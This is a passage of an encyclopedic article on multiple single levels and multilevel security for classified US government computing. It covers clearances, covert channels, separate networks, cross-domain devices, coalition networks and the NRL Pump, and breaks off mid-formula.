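# Multiple Single Levels and Virtualization-Based Secure Workstations

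## Classification levels and the ways to keep them apart on computers

Multiple single levels (MSL) is a way of handling classified information in which each level of secrecy has its own computer, real or virtual, that holds only data at that level. The main alternative is multilevel security (MLS), in which one system holds data at several levels and enforces who may read and write each. Computer scientists have worked on multilevel systems since the 1960s, but the products lost out to cheap commercial computers, and most defense and intelligence agencies ended up with a separate network for each level. A virtualization-based secure workstation makes these separate networks easier to use by dividing one desktop computer into several virtual ones, each connected to a different network. Some recent proposals would protect the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training, on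 similar isolated networks.

### Levels, clearances and need to know

The US government classifies information by the harm that its release could do. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials mark information Top Secret if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Confidential if they could expect lesser damage. Everything else is unclassified, which computer designers treat as a fourth and lowest level. A person's clearance sets the highest classification that they may see.

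Besides a clearance, the order requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know before a person may read a classified file. An engineer with a Secret clearance for work on a cipher machine therefore has no right to browse Secret files about satellites. Agencies formalize part of the need-to-know rule with compartments, which are named categories that cut across the levels. *A Distributed Secure System* (Rushby and Randell, 1983) gives the example of someone with a Secret clearance for the NATO and Atomic compartments, who may read a Secret NATO document but not a Top Secret NATO one or a Confidential one in the Crypto compartment. A computer must keep each combination of level and compartments apart from the others, so there can be far more than four "levels". A security domain is a network run at one level for one set of authorized users, together with its computers and data.

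Suppose that an analyst with a Top Secret clearance is writing a report from three sources: an unclassified press article about a port, a Secret embassy cable and a Top Secret intercept. The report quotes the intercept, so it must also be marked Top Secret. The analyst also owes a shorter, Secret version to a colleague with only a Secret clearance. On paper this is manageable, because the analyst can keep the sources in three folders and nothing moves between them unless someone copies it. On a computer, software can copy data from one file to another without the analyst's involvement.

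### The multilevel rule

The rule that a multilevel system has to enforce fits in two lines:

- No program may read data above its own level.
- No program may write data to a level below its own.

The first line is the ordinary clearance rule applied to software. The second protects against Trojan horses, which are programs with a hidden function that the user would never have chosen to run. A person with a Top Secret clearance has already promised not to give secrets away, but a Trojan horse can leak them without that person's knowledge. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, written in 2005, describes a case that applies easily to the analyst. An attacker hides a macro, a small program that a word processor runs automatically, in the press article. When the analyst opens the article, the macro copies the intercept into an unclassified file that the attacker can read. The analyst has broken no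 rule, and ordinary file permissions do not stop the macro because it runs with all of the analyst's permissions.

With both parts of the rule in force, the macro fails whichever session the analyst opened the article in. In a Top Secret session it can read the intercept but not write to the unclassified file, and in an unclassified session it can write to the file but not read the intercept. The rule must also be mandatory, meaning that no user or administrator can switch it off. If an administrator could, so could a Trojan horse running with an administrator's rights.

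The rule is hard to enforce. Rushby and Randell write that most conventional systems of their day had no way to record a file's classification, that skilled attackers could always break the systems' protections, and that nobody could be sure an enemy had not planted a trap door in the system's own code. Even if a system blocked every forbidden copy, a Trojan horse that had read the intercept could still send it over a covert channel, a seemingly harmless feature of the machine that programs at both levels can observe. Rushby and Randell give the example of free disk space. The hostile program could fill the disk to signal a one and empty it to signal a zero, while an accomplice at the unclassified level keeps checking how much room is left. Anything that two levels share could be abused this way, and on a general-purpose computer they share nearly everything. Cryptosmith reports that developers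 found it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to stop all such flows.

### Four ways to run the computer

The simplest solution is a dedicated computer for each level. Everyone who uses such a machine is allowed to see everything on it, so it needs no access controls of its own, and a locked door can protect it. The analyst then has three computers and reads each source on a separate screen. To quote the press article in the report, the analyst must retype it or carry a disc from the unclassified machine to the Top Secret one, and must write the colleague's version separately on the Secret machine. Rushby and Randell's principal objection to dedicated systems, ahead of the price of the extra machines, was that they provide no controlled sharing between levels, which is one of the main things people want from a secure system.

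System-high operation puts everything on one computer and admits only people cleared for the most sensitive item on it. The analyst can paste from any of the three sources into the report. The rationale, according to Rushby and Randell, is that even a subverted system can reveal secrets only to people who are fit to hold them. That holds only while the machine is not connected to anything less secret. The colleague with the Secret clearance cannot log in, even to read the Secret cable. The agency has to pay for clearances that people's work does not otherwise require, and it loses good people who cannot or will not get one. Once the press article is on the machine, staff must treat it as Top Secret until somebody reviews and releases it.

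System-high operation differs from dedicated operation in users' need to know. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *system high mode* as one in which every user has a clearance and formal approval for all the information on the system, but a need to know for only some of it. Ordinary file permissions are therefore still needed to limit access. In practice, the two modes overlap. For example, a network that carries only Secret data looks single-level from outside, but is system-high internally if its users all hold Secret clearances and work on different projects.

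Periods processing uses one computer for different classification levels at different times. An analyst might do unclassified work in the morning and Secret work after lunch, with someone clearing the machine in between. NIST's entry for *periods processing* calls this step purging or sanitizing. The method saves hardware but takes more time. The analyst can't view sources from two levels together and can carry notes from one period to the next only on paper or a removable disk. It is also hard to trust that the machine has been fully cleared. According to Cryptosmith, security officers worried that Top Secret data would remain in memory or on the hard drive, so some sites bought dedicated computers despite the cost.

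In multilevel operation the machine holds all three sources, each with a label, and enforces the two-line rule itself. The analyst opens a Top Secret session, reads everything, and writes a report that the system labels Top Secret. The colleague can be logged in to the same machine at the same time, and sees the article and the cable but neither the intercept nor the report. This comes closest to what the analyst needs, but the analyst cannot save the Secret version from a Top Secret session, even if every word of it is harmless, because the rule depends on the level of the session and not on the meaning of the text. The analyst must either rewrite the summary in a Secret session from the two lower sources or find someone with the authority to downgrade the existing one.

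### Virtual machines and thin clients

Two later techniques changed what counts as "a separate computer for each level." One is virtualization, which NIST's *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* describes as the simulation of the software or hardware on which other software runs. A computer simulated in this way is called a virtual machine (VM). It runs its own operating system, such as an ordinary copy of Windows, which behaves as though it had a physical machine to itself. Software called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and keeps them apart. The analyst would have three windows on one screen, each a complete desktop on a different network, and would need one physical computer instead of three. The hypervisor must then provide the isolation that physical separation provided before, and specialists disagree about how far to trust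 it. Some would rely instead on a separation kernel, a very small operating system core whose only job is isolation.

A thin client is a device that displays programs running on a server instead of running them itself. It sends the analyst's keystrokes and mouse movements to the server and receives pictures of the screen. The three desktops can then run on three sets of servers in a machine room, one set for each level, while the analyst sees them all on one device.

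### One environment or several

The term "Multiple Single Level" (MSL) comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and the protection of government systems. In *NetTop Eight Years Later* (2008), NSA staff members Meushaw and Simard recalled that the team coined the term because people had confused NetTop, the agency's virtual-machine workstation, with a multilevel secure (MLS) system. In their account, an MLS system is a single environment that protects information objects at several levels. It must track each object's level and check it whenever a program asks for access. An MSL system has several environments, each with data at one level. Objects within an environment do not need labels to separate them, because they all have the same level, and so unmodified commercial software can run there.

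Meushaw and Simard illustrate the difference with two diagrams, each showing three workstations, A, B and C, running as virtual machines on one computer and connecting to three networks. In the MLS version, all the traffic passes through one encryptor, which must handle data and keys for all three levels without mixing them up. In the MSL version, each workstation has its own encryptor. This requires three devices instead of one, but each is simpler because it handles only one level.

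With MLS, the analyst can build a Top Secret report from all three sources in one session. MSL keeps the article, the cable and the intercept in separate environments, so the report cannot draw on all of them until the lower-level material is transferred to the higher-level environment.

### Cross-domain solutions

Security domains are usually connected through a cross-domain solution, an approved device that lets a user view several domains or moves data between them. Heckman, Schell and Reed's *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture* gives the three categories used by the US office that oversees these devices.

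An access solution lets the user work in several domains from one workstation without moving data between them. Virtual-machine desktops and thin clients can both do this. The analyst can then read all three sources at a single desk, but cannot paste the cable into the report. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) describes access as involving no transfer between the domains. NIST's 2022 definition of *access cross domain solution* instead classes access as a type of transfer, in which no user data moves but keyboard and mouse signals go down to the lower domain and screen images come up. The newer definition is more accurate, because keystrokes that leave a Top Secret desktop for a Secret server are a flow from high to low, and a designer has to make sure that they carry nothing else.

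A transfer solution moves the data itself. The simplest kind is a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. A diode pointing upward would bring the press article to the Top Secret side with no path back. A guard checks data against rules before letting it pass. When data moves up, checks such as a virus scan protect the higher domain from infection. When data moves down, the checks protect secrets. Heckman and colleagues describe programs that produce a sanitized version of a sensitive file, and searches for forbidden words. Software often cannot tell reliably whether a text still contains something secret, so a downward transfer may also need a human reviewer, who must know the subject matter under the Department of Defense's definition. The analyst's Secret summary would go this way. Where no approved device exists, people carry the data by hand. *DISA Citadel receives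 cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that Defense Department software developers had often burned CDs to move files between unclassified and classified systems.

A multilevel solution stores data of different levels together and shows each user only what that user's credentials permit. NIST's entry for *multi-level cross domain solution* specifies trusted labels and a mandatory policy, which amounts to MLS confined to one shared service. The categories are not entirely settled, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Cross-Domain Solutions 101* classifies multilevel solutions as transfer solutions. Guards are also hard to classify, because a device connected to two levels must itself keep their data separate. An agency that chooses MSL therefore still depends on some multilevel technology wherever it wants data to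 cross levels automatically, though far less than a fully multilevel computer would need.

### Three questions for any design

Designs for keeping levels apart differ mainly in three ways, the first being what enforces the separation. Rushby and Randell distinguish four kinds of separation: physical, which uses different equipment for each level; temporal, as in periods processing; logical, in which a trusted program divides up one machine; and cryptographic, in which encryption lets several levels share a cable or a disk. An attacker has to defeat whatever enforces the separation, and an official has to judge it before accrediting the system, which means accepting the risk of running it with classified data.

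The designs also differ in what they duplicate. Three dedicated computers each need their own hardware, software, cabling and maintenance. Virtual machines reduce the desktop hardware, but each still needs its own operating system and updates. Data is duplicated too, because the press article has to exist in every environment where somebody wants to quote it.

The third question is how data crosses from one level to another. A person may move it by hand, it may pass through a diode or a guard, or the design may forbid transfer. The answer determines whether the analyst can combine three sources into one report and how long the colleague waits for the Secret version.

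## One network and one computer for each level

The US Defense Department and intelligence agencies do most of their work on three networks: NIPRNet for unclassified data, SIPRNet for Secret data and JWICS for Top Secret data. Anyone who needs all three has traditionally had three computers. This arrangement was already common by 1994, although designers of multilevel systems had hoped to make it unnecessary. That year, Federated Software Group's *Constraints and System Primitives in Achieving Multilevel Security*, a contractor's report for the Defense Department, described a proliferation of command systems, "with one system for each classification level of data".

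### Why separate computers won

Multilevel security was partly a way to save money on hardware. In the 1970s a computer filled a room and served a whole organization, so a second one for Secret work roughly doubled the bill. By the 1990s the second computer was a PC that fit under a desk. Steve Lipner, who worked on multilevel systems for much of the 1970s and 1980s, agrees that a major objective was to avoid giving each user several computers (statement in Neumann, 2024, *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)*). Cheap PCs and network connections removed most of that benefit, but multilevel systems were still inconvenient.

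Lipner gives email as an example of the inconvenience. A user who sends an unclassified reply to a Secret message is writing down, which the multilevel rule forbids, so the user must take extra steps to declassify the reply. Designers could make this easier only by letting more of the software move data downward, which meant more code that could leak secrets and had to be checked. The Air Force ran a multilevel version of the Multics operating system with an email extension of this kind. Its developers claimed that the extension added little to the trusted code, but Lipner recalls being skeptical.

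Users also wanted Windows and the programs that ran on it. Computers on a single-level network could run these programs unmodified, but a multilevel operating system usually required programmers to rewrite them or change them heavily. Meushaw and Simard report several attempts to run Microsoft applications on high-assurance systems such as Trusted Solaris, but none of the results performed acceptably or was easy enough to use. They say that even the national security community chose ordinary Windows machines for their features and low prices, despite repeated warnings about the effect on security.

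The government was too small a customer to persuade Microsoft and its competitors to build what it needed. Companies have secrets too, but they had no use for multilevel products because they do not sort their staff and files into national classification levels. The agencies that could use these products often bought something else. Lipner worked on VAX SVS, a high-assurance system of about 50,000 lines of code at the computer maker DEC. He writes that the government did not buy the multilevel systems that industry tried to build, "and no one else did either". The manufacturers canceled the projects, and as far as Lipner knows, the VAX SVS code and detailed design documents no longer exist.

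NSA tried to add security to commercial products from outside rather than rely on the market to supply it. Its Multilevel Information System Security Initiative offered an encryption card called Fortezza, intended to protect an otherwise ordinary PC. Meushaw and Simard write that it failed because of problems with cost, convenience and compatibility with other products.

Evaluated products were also slow to arrive. The Orange Book, the Defense Department's criteria for secure computers in the 1980s and 1990s, required a small, carefully structured core of trusted code for the higher ratings and formal proofs for the highest. An evaluation could take years, while a new generation of PCs appeared every year or two. A rating for the operating system also did not guarantee that an agency could use the finished system. Federated Software Group, which had spent four years on a multilevel command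 system for Air Force airlift, found that the evaluation process did not adequately cover systems built from many trusted components, so responsibility for them often fell on an official at the organization that had ordered them. Writing the applications took so much time and money that it limited the usefulness of the operating systems underneath.

These sources all worked on high-assurance systems, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure. They disagree about whether it was inevitable. Federated Software Group thought a radically different operating system that better supported developers of trusted applications would narrow the gap in development time. Neumann still sees possibilities for small, tightly constrained multilevel systems on CHERI, an experimental processor design that enforces memory protection in hardware. Lipner thinks usability problems and complexity make the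 model impractical or insufficient for almost all applications.

### The 1999 advisory board report

In the summer of 1999, NSA's most senior advisory board warned that the protection of the government's most sensitive systems had deteriorated badly, according to Meushaw and Simard, who worked on the response. NSA's National Computer Security Center, founded in 1981, had prompted companies to produce numerous high-assurance platforms, but none could compete with the networked Windows PC. By the end of the 1990s, NSA had shifted its effort toward defending network edges, watching for intruders, and managing the remaining risk.

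The board found that commercial technology dominated the most sensitive systems but could not provide the security they needed, and that the government market was too small to make vendors improve it. It concluded that NSA should stop asking users to give up commercial products and find a way to use those products with more assurance. It wanted a solution within a year, and NSA's researchers responded with NetTop.

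Separate networks made the weak security of Windows more tolerable. A PC that holds only Secret data cannot leak Top Secret data, however insecure its software is. But it must still resist malicious code and keep users out of files they don't need to see, and separating the levels does not help with either.

### What each network needs for itself

NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, carries everyday unclassified work and connects to the public internet through monitored gateways. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, uses much the same commercial equipment but has no such connection. It is the main network for military operations. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs both networks. In 2022 its deputy director, Christopher Barnhurst, promised not to forget "that the 'fight' is fought on SIPRNet" (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's secret communications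 network to get upgrade from Booz Allen*). JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs it, and its terminals are in guarded rooms built to prevent eavesdropping.

Inside a building, the separation is mostly physical. Each network has its own cables and switches, and installers keep classified cables away from unclassified ones or run them through protected conduit. Between sites, the networks can share long-distance lines because devices encrypt the classified traffic before it leaves the building. The design relies on physical security and encryption, rather than an operating system, to keep the levels apart.

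The price is duplication at nearly every layer:

| Layer | What each level has of its own | What levels can share |
|---|---|---|
| Desk | A computer | Keyboard, screen and mouse, through an approved switch |
| Building | Cables, wall sockets and network switches | Conduits and rooms, within the rules on spacing and access |
| Long distance | Encryption devices and keys for each classified network | The lines themselves |
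| Servers | Email, file storage, databases and backups | Very little |
| Accounts | A login, a mailbox and often a separate smart card | The background check behind the clearance |
| Updates | A server that distributes patches, and a way to bring them in | The vendor's original patch |
| Staff | Administrators and security monitors with the right clearance | People cleared for the highest level |
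| Approval | An accreditation decision | Some of the test evidence |

Cabling adds to this cost. Meushaw and Simard mention that many intelligence analysts had no internet access at their desks because running one more cable to each desk cost too much. Sharing one keyboard, screen and mouse through a switch saves some desk space, but the agency must still buy, patch and accredit every computer.

Data is duplicated too, since someone has to copy the press article from NIPRNet and the embassy cable from SIPRNet to JWICS for the analyst's report. If the embassy corrects its cable, the copy on JWICS remains wrong until someone copies the correction over. The press article also counts as Top Secret on JWICS, which is one reason separate systems lead to overclassification.

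How much this separation matters depends on the job. Federated Software Group argued that separate single-level sources can work for a person who studies documents over a long period, but not for a commander who has to decide quickly. For example, a flight mission may have data at three levels, and with separate systems the commander sees three fragments and has to combine them mentally. Separate systems are also a poor fit for instruments aboard a submarine or an aircraft, where there is no time to carry anything from one computer to another.

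In 1994 data crossed between levels through one-way electronic gateways or on magnetic media carried across an air gap, where no network connected the two systems. Staff still use both methods, but CDs have replaced tapes and floppy disks. For a transfer upward, a person typically scans the file for malicious code on the lower network, writes it to a disc, labels and logs the disc, and scans the file again on the other side. A transfer downward also needs a review for secrets. Guards handle some common kinds of data, such as email. Both methods are much less convenient than opening a file, so people always have a reason to look for shortcuts.

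### The 2008 infection

In 2008 somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the incident in *Foreign Affairs* two years later. He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, and that it spread undetected through both classified and unclassified systems of Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. The code was a worm known as agent.btz, which copied itself to removable drives attached to an infected computer. Windows could then start it automatically when someone used the same drive on another computer.

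Separating the networks did not stop the worm, which could travel on the drives that people used to carry files from unclassified computers to SIPRNet computers. It could spread this way even if every guard and hypervisor worked correctly.

Getting secrets back out was harder. A worm on an internet-connected PC can receive instructions from its controller and send files in reply, but SIPRNet has no direct internet connection. The security company Kaspersky later found, however, that agent.btz wrote information about each infected computer, along with its own activity logs, to the drives attached to it, so a drive that went back to an unclassified machine carried that information with it. Lynn described the worm as ready to deliver operational plans to an adversary, but did not report that it had delivered any. Separation seems to have helped by replacing a live connection with a slow and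 unreliable one, though the public record is too thin to show how much.

In November 2008 the military banned flash drives on its computers, and it did not ease the ban until February 2010. The ban closed the route the worm had used, but users still had to move data, and CDs remained in use.

### The 2010 disclosures

In early 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables and more than 470,000 battlefield reports and gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. The cables came from a State Department database that other agencies could read over SIPRNet. Manning copied files onto rewritable CDs, which soldiers used for ordinary file transfers, and carried the discs out of the secure workspace.

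Manning had a clearance and a valid account and was allowed to use the computer, so no network boundary failed. SIPRNet is system-high, which means only ordinary permissions can enforce need to know. The permissions on the State Department's database were so loose that an analyst in Baghdad who studied Iraqi militias could download cables from embassies all over the world.

The separation of levels did limit what was in the database, and none of the published cables was Top Secret. But Manning also had access to JWICS, so the leak stayed below Top Secret partly because of what Manning chose to copy. A larger breach of the same type came from JWICS in 2022 and 2023, when Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Air National Guard, took Top Secret documents and shared them on the chat service Discord.

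After the 2010 leak, the State Department cut its database off from SIPRNet, and the Defense Department disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet computers. Defense officials told the Senate in March 2011 that about 12 percent of the machines kept the ability for operational reasons. The department could not disable it on every machine because some people still had to carry data between SIPRNet and other networks.

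A multilevel computer would not necessarily have done better in these two events, which are sometimes taken as arguments against separate networks. The multilevel rule lets a program write upward, so a worm may spread from unclassified to Secret without breaking it. The rule also lets a person with a Secret clearance read Secret files and write them to a disc marked Secret. It could have helped to control removable media, set finer permissions within each level and raise an alarm when one account downloaded a quarter of a million cables. An agency can add all of these controls to single-level networks, and it would need them on a multilevel system too.

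### A network for each coalition

Sharing information with allies makes the arrangement much harder to maintain. A British officer with a Secret clearance can't read every American Secret document, because the United States also decides which countries may receive each one. Two documents at the same level may therefore have different permitted readers, much like documents in different compartments. The usual solution has been a separate network for each group of partners, many of them versions of CENTRIXS (Combined Enterprise Regional Information Exchange System).

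Five allies can form 31 different groups of one or more, and ten can form 1,023. Nobody builds a network for every group, but a new operation often brings a new combination. According to AFCEA's *A New Vision for Mission Partner Networking*, a report from a 2026 conference, Jason Martin, who heads acquisition at DISA, said that many of the coalition networks built and dismantled over the years had become "digital islands". After the attacks of September 2001, Central Command needed access to so many coalition networks that the equipment strained its space and power.

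In June 2026 Lieutenant Colonel David Courter, also of DISA, said that the island of Oahu in Hawaii, home of US Indo-Pacific Command, had 11 different SIPRNets and five versions of CENTRIXS (DefenseScoop, *DISA testing Mission Partner Environment capabilities in Indo-Pacific*, 2026). His main complaint was that so many networks are difficult to defend. DefenseScoop also reported that the Army had nearly 70 separate networks to unify.

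These counts include two kinds of duplication. The 11 SIPRNets are all Secret networks, and there are 11 because different organizations ran their own. An agency could merge them without putting two levels on one computer. The five versions of CENTRIXS separate groups of countries, and merging them requires a way other than physical separation to control who may read what. The officials don't give the cost of either kind. The most detailed cost comparison, from the Air Force's SecureView program, covers only the desktop.

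Separate partner networks may also hinder operations. Martin cited the friendly fire that brought down three American F-15 fighters over Kuwait on March 1, 2026, and said that "we have to assume there was a communication problem". The investigation was still open at the time, so this is an official's assumption, not a finding about the networks.

### Attempts to merge them

The largest consolidation now under way deals with duplication between organizations. DISA has orders to move the everyday NIPRNet and SIPRNet services of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in each region or function, into a system called DoDNet by the end of fiscal 2028. *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands* (Harper, 2026) puts the number of users at about 231,000, at roughly 200 sites. DISA has concluded that only one company, Leidos, can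 do the whole migration, according to Federal News Network's *DISA once again seeks to expand Leidos' Enclave contract* (2026). The plan gives the commands one service provider instead of many, but it does not put Secret and unclassified data on the same computer.

The Mission Partner Environment, the more ambitious effort, is a framework for giving US forces and their allies a single digital workspace. It developed from a network the coalition built for the war in Afghanistan. An earlier version of the plan centered on a cloud service called SABRE, the Secret and Below Releasable Environment. According to AFCEA, SABRE would separate data logically, using identity management and labels attached to the data. Officials call this approach data-centric security, in contrast to network-centric security, where access to a file depends on which network it is on.

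In outline, someone attaches a label to a document that lists, for example, its classification and the countries that may receive it. When a user asks for the document, the system verifies the user's identity, looks up the user's nationality, clearance and other authorizations, and compares them with the label to decide whether to release it. Administrators can add a country to the coalition by changing the authorizations, without installing another network. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, DISA's director, considers this essential because nobody knows in advance who will be in the next coalition, and its membership may change during a war. He said that partner networks based on hardware and network interfaces can't keep up with such changes.

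Progress has been slow. In August 2025 John Hale, DISA's head of product management, said that DISA had done fairly well with cloud services for US users but had "missed the ball" on classified cloud for coalitions, according to Defense One's *DOD's IT agency zooms in on secret cloud for strategic partners* (2025). SOSi (2025), the contractor that built Indo-Pacific Command's mission network, found that existing partner environments were difficult to connect and had no standard way to integrate. It expected data-centric and network-centric systems to coexist in the near term. SOSi had an interest in that forecast because it was promoting its own method of linking existing networks, but DISA's schedule supports the forecast. The agency plans the first usable release of its new infrastructure, the Coalition Information Environment, by January 2027, and Courter has said that nobody fully knows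 yet what a mature version will look like.

The Army avoided part of the problem more simply by lowering the classification. Janes reports that the Army ran operations with partners overseas on a sensitive-but-unclassified variant of the Mission Partner Environment. This makes sharing easier if commanders can do without their Secret data or are willing to treat some of it as less sensitive.

Some evidence that the technology works in exercises appeared in autumn 2026. *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Army and its partners are moving closer to a system that shows all the data on a single screen. General Dynamics Information Technology tested a portable system called Vion during Olympus Fires, an exercise in the Pacific. In *GDIT puts Vion mission partner environment technology through its paces* (Harper, 2026), Jason Myers, a company vice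 president, says that identity checks and data tags ensured that only the right partners could reach each item. This is the seller's own account. Vion was not yet fully under contract, and accreditation was among the next steps.

Some of the obstacles are political. One official said in GovCIO Media's *Indo-Pacific Leaders Say Coalition Comms 'Not a Technical Problem'* that networks can only reflect the agreements between the partners. If two governments have not agreed on what they will share, no one can write the rule that compares a label with a user. A separate network can hide such a disagreement because each side decides what to put on it. With labeled data, someone has to decide who may see each document.

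### A partial return to multilevel security

Data-centric security is multilevel security in most respects. One environment holds data with different labels and controls who may read each item. Coalition labels distinguish countries more often than levels, but the earliest multilevel designs treated compartments the same way. Old problems are likely to return with the labels, although systems now have better encryption and identity checks than they did in the 1980s.

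One such problem is the Trojan horse. Suppose an American officer can open both a US-only report and a plan that Japan may read. A malicious macro in the plan runs with the officer's permissions, copies a paragraph from the report and saves it in the plan. Every identity check succeeds, and the label on the plan still permits Japanese readers. To prevent this, the system must enforce the second line of the multilevel rule and control what a program writes after it has read something more restricted. Myers's description of Vion covers only requests to read. A product that does not also control writing offers the convenience of a multilevel system but lacks the protection that made such systems difficult to build.

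Labels can also be wrong, and choosing them is largely a matter of judgment. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who contributed to Neumann's collection, tried about 25 years ago to build a multilevel system for sensitive internal data at the telephone company AT&T. The system needed guards throughout to move data between levels. Too many people would have had to write them, and Bellovin gave up because there was no assurance that the guards would be correct. A coalition faces the same difficulty whenever an officer summarizes a restricted report for a wider audience.

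A mistake does less harm than it would have in the general-purpose multilevel computer of the 1970s. A wrong label in a coalition environment may disclose American Secret information to the wrong ally, which is serious, but Top Secret intelligence remains on JWICS. SABRE is limited by name to Secret and below, and DoDNet incorporates NIPRNet and SIPRNet but keeps their data separate. Even Neumann, who would like to see multilevel systems revived, considers connecting Secret sites with Top Secret ones too risky.

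## Single-level computers joined by a few trusted devices

Another way to share data between levels is to give each level its own ordinary computers and put small trusted devices on the links between them. Rushby and Randell proposed such a system in 1983. They objected to the cost of plain separation and its lack of controlled sharing, but they also doubted that a general-purpose multilevel operating system would do better. Existing multilevel systems relied on a security kernel, a small trusted core that checked every access. These systems ran three to ten times slower than ordinary ones and often lagged many versions behind them. Their kernels were also so complex that proofs of their security were less convincing than they should have been.

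### The distributed secure system

The hosts in Rushby and Randell's design were standard Unix computers on one local network. Additional software joined their directories, so each machine looked like a folder on the others and users could copy files between machines with the usual commands. The design did not rely on any of this software for security. Each host worked at only one security level, and a trustworthy network interface unit sat between it and the network cable. The unit was a single circuit board that Rushby and Randell expected to cost less than $1,000.

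Each unit held the encryption key for its host's level and encrypted everything the host sent. It also attached a checksum, a short value calculated from the message. If the network delivered a Secret message to a Top Secret unit by mistake, that unit would decrypt it with the wrong key and reject it because the checksum did not match.

The units had to use encryption carefully because the hosts might be hostile. Suppose a Trojan horse on a Secret host sends the blocks XYYXY. Simple encryption turns every X into the same P and every Y into the same Q, so anyone tapping the cable sees PQQPQ and can read off the pattern 01101 without breaking the cipher. The units therefore made the encryption of each block depend on the blocks before it, and started every message with random data. They also cut messages into pieces of equal size and sent dummy messages to disguise which hosts were communicating.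 The last two measures used network capacity and reduced the leak without eliminating it.

The system described so far only reproduced separate networks on a shared cable. Rushby and Randell rejected the obvious next step, letting Top Secret units receive messages from Secret hosts but not reply, for two reasons. A Secret host cannot send a file reliably without confirmation that the other machine has stored it, and a Top Secret host could never request a file, because the request would carry information down to the Secret level.

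The design adds a shared file store. A user on a Secret host "publishes" a file by copying it into the store, and a user on a Top Secret host can later "acquire" a copy. A trusted file manager checks each request against the multilevel rule. An embassy could publish a cable this way, and an analyst could acquire a copy for a Top Secret report but could not change or delete the original.

Storing the files on an ordinary Unix machine created another leak. If the store held 26 Secret files of different lengths, a Trojan horse on a Top Secret host could request the fifth, fourteenth, ninth, seventh, thirteenth and first shortest. Each request is legitimate, but the positions, read as letters of the alphabet, spell ENIGMA. The file manager could not prevent the storage machine from receiving the word, so it tried to keep the machine from passing it on. It used a secret key to calculate a checksum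 for each file and its name, so that the storage machine could not alter or substitute a file without detection. The machine could still signal by returning older versions of a file. The manager detected this only if it happened within about five minutes, and Rushby and Randell accepted the slower leak that remained.

The 1983 article proposed replacing one large trusted operating system with several small devices, each simple enough to examine. The first prototype, sponsored by the UK Ministry of Defence, ran the security functions as ordinary Unix programs, so it could show whether people found the system usable but not whether it was secure.

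### Copying everything upward

In the 1990s the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) applied the same idea to databases. *Improving Inter-Enclave Information Flow for a Secure Strike Planning Application* (Froscher, Goldschlag and colleagues, 1995) describes the problem at Navy sites that tracked ships and planned missions. Most had two copies of the same command system, one more highly classified than the other. A serial cable with one pin cut carried incoming messages up to the higher system, but the lower-level analysts' corrections mostly traveled by tape. The two systems could give the same ship different track numbers, and analysts on the higher system sometimes repeated work or planned with old data.

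NRL's design gave each level a database containing its own data and a copy of everything below it, so a Top Secret query never has to leave the Top Secret machine. *Achieving Database Security Through Data Replication*, by Kang, Froscher and colleagues, describes SINTRA, a prototype they built with commercial Oracle databases behind one trusted computer. They rejected the cheaper option of storing each item once and letting higher databases query lower ones, because the queries would open a covert channel, much like the requests that spelled ENIGMA.

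This takes more storage. With one unit of data at each of three levels, the databases hold:

| Database | Unclassified data | Secret data | Top Secret data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Secret | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Top Secret | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

A multilevel database would need only three units. For *n* levels of equal size, copying upward takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units instead of *n*. The ratio also depends on which levels hold most of the data. If there are 100 units of unclassified data, 10 of Secret and 1 of Top Secret, the three databases hold 321 units instead of 111, because each one holds all the unclassified data.

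The copies also have to stay current. In the Navy design, people at the lower level own the original and make all changes to it. Commercial replication software detects each change and forwards it to the higher database, where users can read the copy but not edit it. If the embassy corrects its cable, the Top Secret copy changes too, without anyone carrying a disc. Froscher and colleagues thought these transfers should not need human review because they move upward and contain database records, not programs. The restriction to records matters because upward transfers can carry malicious code, as the 2008 infection showed.

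Higher-level users cannot correct the copies, however. An analyst with better sources may discover that a merchant ship marked neutral is not neutral. The analyst can note this on the higher system's map, but the lower-level record stays wrong, and correcting it could reveal what a secret source knew.

McDermott and Mukkamala, who compared ways of processing updates for SINTRA, call consistency between the copies the architecture's most critical problem. Changes must arrive, and in a sensible order. For example, a Secret user may base a fuel plan on a ship's new, unclassified position. If the plan reaches the Top Secret database before the position does, readers there see a plan that does not match the ship's recorded position.

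### The NRL Pump

Replication requires a reliable link from the low computer to the high one that carries no useful information back down. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, explain why a strictly one-way link is unreliable. The low computer cannot tell whether a message arrived, so if the high computer has crashed, the low one may delete its only copy. Ordinary networks avoid this with acknowledgments. The receiver confirms each message, and the sender keeps a copy and retransmits it if no confirmation comes.

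A filter could block everything from the high side except acknowledgments, but their timing can still carry a message. Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, give the example of a Trojan horse on the high computer that can make each acknowledgment arrive after either one or two milliseconds. An accomplice on the low side reads these delays as zeros and ones. The number of different signals that fit into *t* milliseconds is

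N(*t*) = N(*t* − 1) + N(*t* − 2),

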